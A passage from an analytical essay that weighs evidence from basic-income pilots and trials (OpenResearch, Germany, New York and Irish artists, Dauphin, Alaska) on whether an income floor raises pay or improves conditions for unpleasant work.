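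The best evidence for higher pay comes from Arlington, Virginia, where recipients' median monthly income from work rose by 36%, compared with 9% in the control group. But Corinth and Mayhew list a 12-point rise in employment for Arlington, so at least some of the increase may have come from people working more rather than from higher pay. The pilot had 200 recipients and only 100 people in the control group.

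The claim about better benefits is based on Seattle, where nearly two-thirds of participants found new jobs. Among those who did, health coverage rose by 13 points and access to a retirement plan nearly tripled. The memo reports no control group for these figures, or for its claim that participants in Seattle and Austin found better-paid jobs. A control group matters because many recipients joined when they were out of work or short of money, and some would have recovered anyway. In the OpenResearch study, full-time work among recipients rose by more than 14 points over three years, but it rose slightly more in the control group.

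The memo's figures for full-time work are better supported because the memo compares nine pilots with their control groups. In Ithaca, New York, full-time work among recipients rose by 10 points during the pilot, and six months after the payments ended it was still higher than in the control group. However, Corinth and Mayhew report no effect on the share of people in Ithaca with any job. If both are right, some recipients moved from part-time to full-time work. That might be an improvement for them, but the figures don't show what the jobs were like.

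Some of the memo's other findings relate more directly to unpleasant work, although most are self-reported. Recipients in Shreveport, Paterson and several other cities said they had given up second or third jobs, or cut back on overtime, to spend more time with their children. If people generally drop their least attractive hours first, employers who rely on evening and weekend shifts would notice first. The memo doesn't say what the jobs were.

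Two pilots for particular occupations suggest that cash can also keep people in low-paid work. In Colorado, $500 a month for people who look after children in their own homes cut the share thinking of leaving the field by more than 19 percentage points. In New York, artists who received payments spent nearly four more hours a week on their art than those who didn't. Van der Veen and Van Parijs would expect this of work that people enjoy. Childcare is harder to classify because it can be both rewarding and exhausting, and the payments may simply have made low earnings bearable.

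### From the pilots to pay

If recipients held out for better offers, they would end up with higher wages than the control group, and even a small pilot could detect this. Landry found no such rise, which counts against the idea that $300 to $1,000 a month, for a few years at most, has this effect. The result doesn't rule out the wider pay gap between unpleasant and pleasant jobs that van der Veen and Van Parijs predicted, which could leave average pay unchanged.

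Like the 1970s trials, the pilots were too small to affect local pay. Even in Los Angeles, the 3,202 recipients were less than 0.1% of residents.

The fall in employment can give a rough idea of what would happen if a floor covered everyone. On average, about 53% of recipients had a job when the pilots began, so a fall of 3.2 points is about 6% of their work. Under the assumptions used earlier for the 1970s trials, low-paid work would pay about 6% more if recipients did all of it, and 3% more if they did half. Using Landry's smaller estimate, the rise would be between 1% and 2.5%. Across these estimates, a dirty job that paid $12 an hour would pay about 15 to 70 cents more. The pilot data don't include which jobs people left, so they can't show whether clean jobs would gain less.

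## Whether recipients hold out for better pay or better conditions

Surveys in most of the city pilots covered whether recipients had a job but little about what it was like. The OpenResearch study in Texas and Illinois collected data on many aspects of work, from hourly pay to boredom, and a German trial recorded the lowest pay and the poorest conditions people said they would accept in a new job. These two trials are the most direct evidence on whether a floor makes people choosier about jobs, which has to happen before it can raise the pay of unpleasant work.

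Choosier recipients might take better conditions instead of higher pay, so we have to look at both.

### The OpenResearch study

From November 2020 to October 2023, two non-profit organisations paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 people picked at random in and around Dallas and Chicago, and $50 a month to a control group of 2,000. The non-profit OpenResearch ran the study. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2025) reports the results. The participants were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes of up to three times the poverty line. At the start, 58% had a job. The payment raised the average household's income by about 40%, and recipients kept all of it whatever they earned, so any change in their work was an income effect.

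In *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"*, their plan for the study, Vivalt, Bartik and colleagues noted that unearned income might change people's bargaining power with employers. They also listed the measures of choosiness and job quality they would use.

Recipients were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be in work than the control group, and they worked about 1.4 fewer hours a week. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. Most of the fall in hours came from people having no job, and nearly all the lost hours came from main jobs rather than second or third ones. In other pilots, by contrast, recipients described dropping second jobs and overtime.

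Recipients also stayed out of work 0.8 months longer than the control group, whose average spell without a job lasted 7.8 months. We would expect this if recipients were turning down offers, but also if they were looking less hard or enjoying the time off.

An American with past earnings similar to the participants' could claim roughly $200 a week in unemployment benefit, close to what recipients were getting. Yet Vivalt and colleagues calculate that the payment lengthened spells out of work by clearly less than expected from research on unemployment benefit. One likely reason is that recipients kept the $1,000 when they started a job.

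### What recipients asked for

The surveys asked job seekers what they would accept. In the table, the standard error measures how far an estimate could be off by chance. A difference smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| | Control group | Difference for recipients | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest hourly pay they would accept | $18.30 | −$0.28 | $0.51 |
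| Would take any job offered | 16% | +1 point | 2 points |
| Months they were willing to search | 7.2 | +0.1 | 0.3 |
| Job must be interesting or meaningful | 70% | +6 points | 3 points |
| Job must have flexible hours | 74% | +5 points | 2 points |
| Job must have a comfortable workplace | 80% | +2 points | 2 points |
| Job must offer high income potential | 78% | −1 point | 2 points |

The lowest pay recipients would accept was slightly below the control group's, and the payments are unlikely to have raised it by more than about 70 cents an hour. On average, the two groups applied for jobs with the same pay. Among people without a job, recipients were no more likely than the control group to say that they couldn't find suitable work.

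Recipients may have become choosier about interesting work and flexible hours. But the survey listed ten possible requirements, so one or two differences could appear by chance, and neither of these remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. If the differences are real, they concern dull or rigid jobs more than dirty or dangerous ones.

Recipients' job search changed more clearly. They were 6 percentage points more likely than the control group to have looked for a job in the previous three months, partly because many started looking as the payments neared their end. But they sent about 0.8 fewer applications than the control group, which averaged 5.5. Counted another way, the drop was half as large and could be due to chance. Vivalt and colleagues say recipients were searching either a little less intensively or more selectively. To find out which,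 they looked at the kinds of jobs people applied for and found little change.

### The jobs they ended up with

Vivalt and colleagues measured job quality with an index built from 35 questions. Its six parts covered hourly pay, whether the person did informal work, whether people had enough hours, what the employer provided, how stable the work was, and daily life at work. The researchers put every answer on a common scale, averaged the answers within each part and then averaged the parts.

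Recipients scored about 0.01 standard deviations lower on the index than the control group. The study rules out an improvement of more than 0.022 standard deviations, which for hourly pay would be about 20 cents.

The index is a poor guide to unpleasant work, though, because of how its parts are weighted. Hourly pay counts for a sixth of it, but safety counts for only about a hundredth because it is one of 19 questions about daily life at work. If every recipient had rated their workplace a full point safer on the five-point scale, the index would have risen by only about 0.01, so the individual answers are more useful.

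| | Control group | Difference for recipients | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $17.26 | −$0.11 | $0.37 |
| Safety and health conditions (1–5) | 4.22 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Work is not boring (1–5) | 3.11 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Supervisor treats them fairly (1–5) | 4.05 | +0.03 | 0.04 |
| Works irregular shifts | 19% | +1 point | 1 point |
| Shift cancelled at short notice in the past month | 9% | +2 points | 1 point |
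| Number of sources of stress at work | 1.25 | +0.09 | 0.05 |

Recipients earned 11 cents an hour less, and the study rules out a rise of more than about 60 cents, or 3.5%. Their jobs were no safer and no less boring. The few differences that stand out, such as more cancelled shifts and more sources of stress, suggest worse jobs, but they could be due to chance. No question covered dirt, heavy lifting or low standing separately.

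Before the results were out, the researchers asked members of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American network of academic economists, to predict them. The 43 who answered the questions on employment predicted fairly accurately how much less people would work. But on average they expected hourly pay to rise by more than is consistent with the results.

### What the American figures leave out

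The questions about job quality went only to people with a job, so anyone who had left a bad job and was still looking for a better one is missing. About 74% of the control group had a job. Suppose the extra 3.9 in every 100 recipients who were out of work had all left jobs that paid $12 an hour. Average pay among those still working would then be about 30 cents higher, though nobody had received a raise. The pay estimate is too imprecise to show whether this happened. The safety estimate is also too imprecise, since the average rating would have risen by less than a tenth of a point if the leavers had all rated their workplace 3 out of 5. The study can't show whether the people who stopped working had the worst jobs.

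Recipients also knew when the money would stop. The organisations told them at the start and reminded them five times in the final year, and in interviews nobody seemed to doubt the end date. A person with $1,000 a month for life can give up a steady job and take years to find a better one, but a person with 18 months of payments left may be wiser to keep their job.

The first year overlapped with the worst of the pandemic. The researchers gave more weight to the later surveys, so most of the evidence comes from 2022 and 2023, when American unemployment was very low. The control group also did well in those years, and its share with a job rose from 59% to an average of 74%. If better jobs were easy to find without help, the payments would have made less difference.

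A floor is most likely to affect low-paid workers. Recipients without a bachelor's degree cut their work by about two hours a week, while those with one barely changed their hours. But job quality did not improve in either group, and it may have fallen slightly among those without a degree. Recipients in Texas cut back more than those in Illinois. Because Texas has a lower minimum wage, Vivalt and colleagues considered whether recipients there had refused the worst-paid jobs. They thought this unlikely, because the lowest pay recipients would accept had not risen.

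### The German trial

The German trial that Bernhard and colleagues designed is useful because participants answered direct questions about working conditions as well as pay. *Mein Grundeinkommen* ("My Basic Income"), a charity funded mostly by small donations, paid for it. Over two million people applied. The researchers kept only those aged 21 to 40 who lived alone, had a personal income of between €1,100 and €2,600 a month, and had not been unemployed for more than a year. They sorted suitable applicants into groups of 32 similar people and picked about two from each at random, which gave them 107 recipients and a control group of 1,580. The recipients got €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021.

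The sorting made the two groups closely alike, which partly makes up for the small number of recipients. But these were not people stuck in the worst jobs. About 94% already earned money from work, fewer than 4% were looking for a job, and the average recipient worked 38 hours a week.

| Average over the three years | Control group | Recipients | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
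| Lowest monthly pay for a new job, after tax | €2,497 | €2,424 | −€73 | €84 |
| Conditions a new job must offer (score) | 7.05 | 7.08 | +0.03 | 0.13 |
| Satisfaction with conditions in their present job (score) | 6.1 | 6.3 | +0.2 | 0.1 |
| Applications sent in the past six months | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Hours a week spent looking for another job | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

Recipients would have taken a new job for slightly less money, and they asked for about the same conditions. These small differences are in the direction van der Veen and Van Parijs would expect for pleasant work, but they could easily be due to chance. Still, recipients are unlikely to have raised the pay they asked for by more than about €90, or 4%.

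The payments did not lead people to change jobs more often. In social security records, the share working for a new employer was about 4 percentage points lower among recipients, with a standard error of 3.3 points. The true effect may be zero, but a rise of more than about 2.5 points is unlikely. Recipients also sent a third fewer applications, the clearest difference in the table. Bernhard and colleagues had expected the money to move people towards jobs with better conditions and lower pay, and were surprised that it did not.

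Recipients seem to have used the money to improve the jobs they had, though all of the changes could be due to chance. They worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and the share of their time in full-time jobs fell by 5 percentage points while the share in part-time jobs rose by 3. Their commutes shortened by 3.4 kilometres, but the standard error is almost twice that. Among the 99 recipients in the official records, a 5-point fall in full-time work is about five people.

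The pattern fits Miller's finding that payments to rural American men in the 1970s made those who already had a good job less likely to leave it. A trial with 107 people in steady work can't show whether someone in an abattoir would have left.

### Artists in New York and Ireland

Van der Veen and Van Parijs also predicted that people with an income floor would do attractive work for little pay. Artists are a good group to test this on, because many already do badly paid work they enjoy and fund it with other jobs.

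In 2022, a programme called Creatives Rebuild New York began paying $1,000 a month for 18 months to 2,400 artists in New York State. It chose them by lottery from over 22,000 applicants, giving extra entries to people from groups the organisers considered disadvantaged, such as disabled people, carers and immigrants. Noonan and Woronkowicz (2025), in *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model*, surveyed recipients and unsuccessful applicants towards the end of the payments.

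The researchers wanted to test a theory by the economist David Throsby, in which artists want to spend as much time as they can on their art but also have to earn enough to live on. Suppose a painter works 40 hours a week and needs $800. Painting brings in $10 an hour and a shop job pays $25, so the painter can paint for about 13 hours and has to spend the other 27 in the shop. With an unconditional $1,000 a month, or about $230 a week, the painter needs to earn only $570, so they can accept lower earnings and paint for about 29 hours.

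The artists moved in this direction, but much less than my painter would. Besides spending nearly four extra hours a week on their art, recipients worked 2.4 fewer hours outside the arts than the comparison group. The average artist in the survey worked about 15 hours a week outside the arts, so this was a drop of about a sixth. Recipients earned less from both the arts and other work.

Recipients spent more time on art and earned less from it, so each hour of art must have brought in less money. That could mean that they accepted lower fees, as the 1986 argument predicts. It could also mean that they spent the extra time on work nobody had commissioned, which would not affect what galleries or theatres have to pay. Noonan and Woronkowicz describe another model, by Franco Papandrea and Robert Albon, that shows how the first could happen. In it, artists keep moving between the two kinds of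 work until

arts pay + what the enjoyment is worth = pay in other work

Someone who enjoys painting enough to give up $5 an hour for it will paint for $15 rather than work in a shop for $20. If an income floor makes them need the money less, they might give up $8 and paint for $12.

The New York figures are less reliable than those from the other two trials. About 56% of recipients answered the survey, but only 23% of unsuccessful applicants did. Noonan and Woronkowicz gave more weight to respondents from groups that were less likely to answer, which made recipients and unsuccessful applicants very similar in age, race, type of art and many other respects. But weighting can't correct for things they did not measure, such as commitment to art. Earnings were also very uneven and self-reported, and recipients may have been keen to show that the programme had helped them make art.

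Ireland ran a longer scheme, from August 2022 to February 2026. The government paid €325 a week to 2,000 arts workers chosen at random from about 8,000 eligible applicants, and another 1,000 or so served as a control group. *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts* (Baker, 2026) says the government published five reports during the pilot but has not yet published the final one. According to Creatives Unite's *Ireland*, an assessment after two years found that the payments had boosted recipients' creative practice and wellbeing. That fits the New York results, but it doesn't show whether artists worked for less or which other jobs they gave up.

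The Irish government has since made the scheme permanent. It will pay 2,000 artists for three years and then choose another 2,000. More than 10,000 people applied for the first round. The rollout has been slow. *Rollout of Basic Income for arts Scheme described as a 'shambles'* (Loughlin, 2026) reports that officials had approved 780 applicants by mid-October and another 450 in November. According to Baker, the total was 1,247 by early December, and the remaining places were waiting on appeals from people officials had ruled ineligible. *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that some artists will not be paid until 2027.

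Even if the Irish results match New York's, they will cover only people who had chosen attractive but badly paid work before they were offered a floor. In the OpenResearch study, recipients were more likely than the control group to have an idea for a business but no more likely to have started one, and they spent most of the time they gained on leisure. In Germany, self-employment did not rise. The prediction about attractive work seems to hold for people who already have a vocation, but there is no sign yet that a floor leads many other people to find one.

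### Why choosier answers did not lead to better jobs

The simplest explanation is that recipients weren't much choosier about jobs. In both trials, the lowest pay they would accept was slightly lower than in the control group, and their answers to only two of the ten questions in the American trial about what a job must offer suggested higher standards.

These answers may not be a good guide to what people do, however. American job seekers said they would not work for less than an average of $18.30 an hour, but the people in the study who had jobs earned $17.26. Some of the job seekers presumably accepted less than their stated minimum.

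The study could also have missed a small amount of holding out. Suppose that job offers pay between $12 and $22 an hour, all wages in that range are equally likely, and someone accepts any offer of at least $14. They turn down one offer in five, and the jobs they accept pay $18 on average. If they spend 0.8 months longer out of work than the usual 7.8 only because they are choosier, their lowest acceptable wage must have risen to about $14.75, which would raise their average pay to about $18.37. Only people who had found a new job since the payments started would gain this 37 cents, so the average gain for everyone in work would be well within the study's margin of error. A 75-cent rise in the lowest acceptable wage is barely compatible with the survey results, so choosiness probably explains at most part of the extra time out of work.

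Recipients may also have had nothing better to hold out for, as Birnbaum and De Wispelaere warned. If recipients without a degree faced about the same vacancies as before, waiting an extra month would not have helped them much.

Many recipients seem to have preferred more free time to a better job. Vivalt and colleagues conclude that as people's incomes rose, leisure became more valuable to them than the extra money from working, "at least given the kind of work that is available". If all the jobs people can get are fairly unattractive, working less may be the easiest way to avoid bad conditions.

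People's ratings of their own jobs may also hide improvements. The theory predicts that people with more money will mind bad conditions more, so they might give the same freezing warehouse a lower score, and a move to a somewhat better job could then show up as no change. This can't be the whole explanation, because recipients also reported the same hourly pay and irregular shifts as the control group, which are facts rather than ratings.

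Neither trial directly measured the compensating differential, the extra pay people would want for a dirty or dangerous job. In the earlier worked example, a $1,000 basic income raised it by $100 a month. The trials would have detected such an increase only if it had led enough recipients to leave unpleasant jobs that the averages for safety or boredom changed.

Employers could still notice the fall in applications, which was about 15% in the United States and a third in Germany. If everyone had a floor and applied for fewer jobs, vacancies would be harder to fill. But in the American trial, recipients applied for jobs that paid the same on average as those the control group applied for, so employers with better-paid vacancies probably lost applicants too. Low pay in general might then rise while the premium for unpleasant work barely grew, as in the earlier example, where it rose by only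 12 cents an hour.

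## What happened to pay when a whole town was covered: Dauphin, Manitoba

Recipients in the American and German trials applied for fewer jobs, but there were too few recipients for employers to notice. In Dauphin, a small town in rural Manitoba, employers had to find staff where everyone could claim an income floor. The town was part of the same Canadian experiment as the randomised trial in Winnipeg, and researchers surveyed employers in Dauphin before and after the payments began.

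Only a saturation site, where the whole town is covered, can show whether a floor changes the going wage. Suppose a creamery needs five workers, and 20 people would take the job at $2.50 an hour. If two of them receive a floor and won't work for less than $3, the creamery can still hire from the other 18 at $2.50. If all 20 receive a floor and 17 won't work for less than $3, only three will come for $2.50, and the creamery has to offer $3 to fill the other two jobs.

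Even so, a permanent national floor might affect pay differently. It might raise pay by more, because employers in Dauphin could hire commuters from outside the area, who had no floor, and the payments lasted only about three years. But it might raise pay by less, because the federal and provincial governments paid for Dauphin's floor with money from outside the town. Recipients spent some of that money locally, which could raise pay by making shops busier even if nobody turned down a job. The money for a national floor would have to come largely from the country's own taxes.

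### How the floor worked

The payments ran from around the end of 1974 to the end of 1977. According to Calnitsky and Latner, staff knocked on every door in Dauphin to explain the programme, and residents could join at any time by post. In 2014 Canadian dollars, a family of four with no earnings received $19,500 a year. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, reaching zero at earnings of $39,000.

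The guarantee was about 49% of median household income in 1976. It was more generous relative to local incomes, since median household income in and around Dauphin was only $24,758 in the 1971 census.

About 12,000 people lived in the town and the surrounding rural municipality, and between 18 and 20% of them received a payment at some point. The others could still have claimed if their earnings had fallen, so they might have bargained harder or turned down a bad job without appearing in the payment records. Some people who enrolled described the programme as a kind of insurance, and one joined "to back up my financial state in case of sickness".

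### How many people stopped working

Calnitsky and Latner followed 147 households in Dauphin that received the payments, 45 households elsewhere in rural Manitoba that received them on the same terms, and 100 rural control households that received no payments. They counted a household as working in any month when somebody in it earned a wage.

| Share of households with wages | Two years before | Three years during | Change |
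|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 79.0% | 75.7% | −3.4 points |
| Scattered recipients | 78.0% | 66.4% | −11.6 points |
| Dauphin recipients | 75.3% | 60.6% | −14.7 points |

The control group's fall of 3.4 points is a rough guide to what would have happened without the payments. Subtracting it from Dauphin's 14.7-point fall leaves 11.3 points, or about 15% of the Dauphin households that had been working.

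The scattered recipients received the same payments as people in Dauphin, but most of their neighbours received none. Their work fell by 3.1 points less than in Dauphin. Calnitsky and Latner attribute this gap, nearly 30% of the total effect, to the influence of friends and neighbours, which the researchers had worried a scattered trial would miss. One young man said he had joined the programme because "everybody else was".

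However, the standard error on the 3.1 points is 2.1, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the published standard errors are about the size they would be if each household's months were separate observations. A household with no wages in March usually has none in April either, so 147 households provide much less information than several thousand independent household-months would. The 11.3 points would probably still be statistically significant with a larger standard error, but the community effect would not.

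A bigger problem is that families in Dauphin decided for themselves whether to enrol, while researchers picked the control group. People who had just lost a job had more reason to join. One 58-year-old woman said she was joining partly because her employer was going out of business, so she would have stopped earning with or without the programme. Dauphin's recipients were also older, with 39% of the sample over 50 compared with 13% of the control group, so more of them were close to retirement.

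Calnitsky and Latner also used different sources for the two periods, taking wages before the programme from interviews and wages during it from the office that calculated the payments. As in the other trials, recipients had a reason to under-report their earnings.

Census data avoid these problems because they cover everyone in the town and nobody's payment depended on the answers. After adjusting for age, Calnitsky and Latner found that about the same share of men were in the labour force in Dauphin as in the rest of Manitoba outside Winnipeg in 1971 and 1981. In 1976, midway through the experiment, Dauphin's share was clearly lower. There was no such gap for women. This suggests that some people withdrew from work, but it doesn't establish how many.

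The fall was largest in young households, at 18.6 points, and in households headed by a single adult, at 16.2 points, compared with 7.4 points among couples. These results don't fit easily with another finding by Riddell and Riddell, which Green summarises. Single mothers in the Manitoba experiment who had been on welfare, or probably had been, were 14% more likely to work once they could keep part of their earnings. But the single adults in Dauphin were a more mixed group, and many had not been on welfare.

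There is little sign that people were escaping unpleasant jobs. Calnitsky and Latner read 322 written comments on why people had joined the programme. In 35 of them, the reasons suggested that people were working less: they couldn't find a job, were too ill or old to work, wanted to study or were looking after family. The question was about joining the programme, so some people may have left a bad job without mentioning it.

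### What employers reported

The experiment's planners had noticed that the American trials studied workers as if employers would not change their behaviour. In November 1974, just before the payments began, they posted a questionnaire to every business in Dauphin and in seven control towns. They sent it again in late August 1975, about nine months into the programme, then dropped it when the research budget ran short. The completed forms went into an archive, and nobody analysed them until Calnitsky scanned and transcribed them for the dissertation described earlier.

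Over the two dates, firms returned 292 usable forms from Dauphin and 1,155 from the control towns. They reported the pay and hours of anyone they had hired in the previous four months and of any job they had tried to fill in the previous four weeks. They also reported whether anyone had applied for work.

| Change from November 1974 to August 1975 | Dauphin | Control towns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
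| Median hourly pay on advertised vacancies | +22% | no change | +22 points |
| Median hourly pay of new hires | +18% | +12% | +6 points |
| Firms that received applications | 54% to 42% | about 55% both times | −12 points |
| Firms that hired nobody | 56% to 73% | 63% to 61% | +19 points |
| Average hires per firm | 1.94 to 1.10 | 1.41 to 1.39 | −0.82 |
| Average weekly hours of new hires | −3% | +4.5% | −7.5 points |

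The last column is a difference-in-differences estimate. Hires per firm fell by 0.84 in Dauphin and by 0.02 in the control towns, so the estimated effect of the floor is a fall of 0.82. This method removes the effect of anything that changed by the same amount everywhere, such as a general rise in prices, but not the effect of anything else that happened only in Dauphin.

Calnitsky concludes that workers had become scarcer. If Dauphin's firms had just needed fewer staff, they would have had no reason to offer more money. Higher pay with fewer applications and fewer hires is what we would expect if people were holding back from taking jobs.

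Comments from two employers point the same way. The owner of a business with 40 staff complained that applicants were "not willing to train at reduced salary". Another employer said that the programme was "just spoiling people rotten" and that it had become almost impossible to hire help. Calnitsky had no way to tell how common these views were.

### Does the 22% rise hold up?

The two measures of pay give quite different results. Calnitsky prefers the 22% figure because vacancies reflect the most recent conditions, while the figures for new hires cover four months, some of which might have come before workers and firms had adjusted to the programme. But those four months ran from late April to late August 1975, and the payments had started several months earlier.

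The 22% also depends on advertised pay in the control towns not having changed, which is odd because the pay of their new hires rose by 12%. If advertised pay there had also risen by 12%, the estimated effect in Dauphin would have been 10 points instead of 22. Pay tends to cluster at round figures, so a median can stay still for a while and then jump, for example from $2.25 to $2.75 an hour, a rise of 22%.

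Each median is based on few firms. If the 292 forms from Dauphin were split evenly between the two dates, there were about 146 for each. In August 1975, 27% of firms, or about 39, had hired somebody, and probably fewer had been looking for staff in the previous four weeks.

Calnitsky gives no standard errors, but we can estimate them roughly. If pay at a typical firm differs from the average by about 30%, and half as many firms advertised a job as hired someone, chance alone would typically move the difference in advertised pay by about 12 points and the difference in new hires' pay by about 8. The 22-point rise in advertised pay is just under twice what chance would typically produce, so it is suggestive, but the 6-point rise in new hires' pay could easily be due to chance.

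The median can also rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose nine firms advertise jobs at $2.20, $2.30, $2.40, $2.50, $2.60, $2.90, $3.20, $3.50 and $4.00 an hour. The median is $2.60. If the four worst-paid jobs disappear, the median of the other five is $3.20, which is 23% higher. Dauphin's firms hired 43% fewer people in the second survey, so a change like this is possible, though losing only the worst-paid jobs would be an extreme case. The rise would still be an effect of the floor if those jobs disappeared because nobody would take them, and the model by Bernhard and colleagues predicts something similar for unpleasant jobs. It would not be an effect of the floor if the firms had less work.

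The two surveys also covered different seasons, the first from July to November and the second from late April to August. Farming matters in all these towns, so much of the seasonal change should cancel out, but Dauphin may have had its own pattern. Calnitsky and Latner describe its labour market as seasonal, and one recipient said the payments helped most in winter, when work was scarce. There was only one survey before the programme began, so nobody can tell whether pay in Dauphin usually rose more than elsewhere between autumn and summer, or whether it was already growing faster.

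There is also only one treated town. If a large building project had started in Dauphin in the spring of 1975, or a big employer had closed, its effect would be mixed in with the floor's. Saturation trials usually deal with this by covering many randomly chosen towns or villages.

Finally, only 19.5% of the forms came back usable, with 21.8% in Dauphin and 19.0% in the control towns. Calnitsky points out that these rates are close, that they did not change between the two surveys, and that the control towns gave similar answers both times. If annoyed employers in Dauphin had rushed to reply in 1975, the response rate there should have risen.

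That is a reasonable defence, but the kinds of firms that replied could have changed even if the number did not. The letter sent with the second survey told businesses that they were part of a study of government income assistance, and added, "Perhaps your own business has been affected". An employer who was struggling to find staff might have been more inclined to reply to this letter in Dauphin than in a town with no programme.

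Calnitsky also suggests that the survey may understate the effect because its sample includes large unionised employers, which were more likely to employ commuters and could raise pay by only about 10% a year under the wage controls of the time. The point about commuters is fair, but Canada's federal wage controls began in October 1975, after the second survey, so they can't have held down the pay it recorded.

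### Is a rise that large plausible?

The fall in work gives a rough check on the 22% rise in pay. Recipients were about 15% less likely to be working. Under the textbook assumptions used for the earlier trials, this would raise pay by 3% if recipients did a fifth of the work in Dauphin, by about 7.5% if they did half, and by 15% if they did all of it. Even 15% is well below 22%, although the predicted rise could be larger if few other people were willing to take the jobs, or if residents who never claimed were also bargaining harder.

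The two studies are hard to reconcile in another way. If pay in Dauphin rose by 22%, it should have drawn some people back into work, so recipients there should have cut back their work less than the scattered recipients, who had the same payments but no such raise. They seem to have cut back slightly more. Perhaps the influence of friends and neighbours outweighed the higher pay, or recipients didn't care much about a raise when the taper took half of it. The simplest explanation is that pay rose by less than 22%.

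A pay rise of between 3 and 10% would fit most of this evidence. It would be close to the 6-point gap for new hires and within the chance variation for advertised pay. The survey is too small to give a precise figure or to rule out no change in pay.

The evidence is somewhat stronger against the claim that employers would pay less. If Dauphin's employers had cut wages because the government was topping them up, we would expect pay to have fallen relative to the control towns. Instead, it rose on both measures, and fewer people applied for jobs. But Dauphin's floor was fairly generous. According to BIEN, an international network of researchers and campaigners for basic income, Calnitsky accepts that a floor could help employers exploit workers if it replaced parts of the welfare state and left people less secure.

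Calnitsky has described the result with varying confidence. The 2016 dissertation reports a "large increase" in the wages that Dauphin's firms offered. The essay *Debating Basic Income* (2017) argues that the programme "forced Dauphin businesses to raise wage offers" and uses this to dismiss the idea that a floor subsidises employers, but concedes that there is no evidence on whether firms replaced the workers who left. The abstract of *The employer response to the guaranteed annual income* (2020), the journal article that grew out of the dissertation, is more cautious. It gives no figures for the rise in pay and says only that the survey supports the view that a floor pulls wages up. Three years later, Green still called the effect of a basic income on wages "an open question".

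### Which jobs paid more

Calnitsky's figures combine every kind of job, so we can't tell from them whether pay rose more for dirty, dangerous or dull work. If pay rose by the same percentage in every job, the premium for unpleasant work would have grown only a little, as in the earlier example. Even the full 22% rise would have increased a premium of 50 cents an hour to 61 cents.

The randomised trial in Winnipeg suggests why people stopped working. In *Life after Work*, Calnitsky, Latner and Evelyn Forget found that the payments led more people to be out of work because they wanted to study, care for relatives or simply not work, but that the largest increase was among people dissatisfied with the work available. *Debating Basic Income* reports that the share of people who gave this last kind of reason rose by 5.9 percentage points more among recipients than in the control group.

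This doesn't clearly show that people were refusing unpleasant jobs, because the category covers only three answers: there was a labour dispute, no jobs were available, or the wages on offer were too low. Only the last clearly suggests that people were holding out, and it concerns pay rather than conditions. Someone who turned down a job because it was filthy would have had to choose one of these answers or one of the others, such as not wanting to work.

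The firms' original forms are still in the archive in Winnipeg. If they identify each employer's line of business, a researcher could compare pay at the dirtier and cleaner firms, using outside ratings of each occupation as Miller did for the rural American trial. About 39 firms were hiring in Dauphin in August 1975, and perhaps a dozen would be in the dirtier group, so the comparison could detect only a very large difference.

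## Other places where nearly everyone was paid: Alaska and rural Kenya

Dauphin's payments stopped after three years. Alaska has paid a yearly dividend to almost all its residents since 1982, and in rural Kenya the charity GiveDirectly has given money to thousands of households, village by village. In both places, enough people received money that it could have affected local pay. But higher pay would not necessarily mean that people were turning down bad jobs, because pay can also rise for another reason.

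### Fewer workers or busier shops

Recipients can raise pay by taking fewer jobs or by spending the money locally, because shops and builders then need more staff. The textbook model used for the earlier trials, with the same assumptions, shows how these two effects differ.

| What the payments do | Pay | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| People offer 7% fewer hours | +7% | −2.1% |
| Employers want 3% more hours | +3% | +2.1% |
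| Both at once | +10% | no change |

In the last row, people work exactly as many hours as before, but pay is 10% higher. So finding no change in employment doesn't show whether pay changed. We can tell which effect was stronger if we know what happened to both pay and hours. If pay rises while hours fall, that suggests people are holding back from work, and if both rise, that suggests more spending.

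Extra spending raises pay in the trades people buy from. A roofer and a florist might both earn more, so the premium for unpleasant work would not necessarily grow.

### The Alaska dividend

Alaska puts part of its oil royalties into an investment fund and pays some of the returns to residents as a dividend each autumn. Everyone who has lived there for a year, including children, gets the same amount. The dividend was $331 in 1984 but has usually exceeded $1,000 since 1996, according to *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022). The average household gets about $3,900 a year.

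Almost everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, so the state has no control group. Jones and Marinescu built one, called a synthetic control, from a weighted average of other states. They chose the weights so that the average resembled Alaska between 1977 and 1981 in employment, age, education and industry. In the comparison of employment, Utah and Wyoming make up about three-quarters of the average. They compared Alaska with this average from 1982 to 2014. To see how large a gap chance could produce, they repeated the comparison 1,836 times, mostly for states and years in which no dividend began.

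The share of Alaskans with a job was only 0.1 percentage points higher than in the synthetic Alaska, give or take about 3 points. The share working part-time, which was about 10% before the dividend, was 1.8 points higher than in the synthetic Alaska. Married women accounted for much of this difference. Some people may have switched from full-time to part-time jobs, and others may have entered work part-time. When Jones and Marinescu also matched states on oil production, in the online appendix, the rise in part-time work halved to 0.9 points and could be due to chance.

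Jones and Marinescu had expected employment to fall. In a study of lottery winners, a prize of $140,000 reduced employment by 2 percentage points. An average household's dividends over a lifetime are worth about $119,000 today, which implies a fall of 1.7 points. Their explanation is that spending created jobs and made up the difference. Suppose Alaskans spend half of an average dividend of $1,495, that 69% of this goes on local goods and services, and that every $100,000 spent locally supports 1.9 jobs:

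0.5 × 0.69 × 1.9 × ($1,495 ÷ $100,000) ≈ 0.01

That is about one extra job per 100 people, so the net effect should be a fall of 0.7 points, well within the margin of error.

If this is right, businesses that sell to Alaskans, such as restaurants and builders, should have done better than industries that sell to the rest of the world. Jones and Marinescu found no change in employment in local trades and a fall of 4.8 points in the industries that sell elsewhere. However, they could not match Alaska well for this test. Their comparison is almost entirely Oregon for the exporting industries and 90% West Virginia for local trades. The two results also imply a large fall in total employment, which did not happen, so either the remaining industries grew a lot or Oregon is a poor comparison for Alaska.

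### What happened to Alaskan pay

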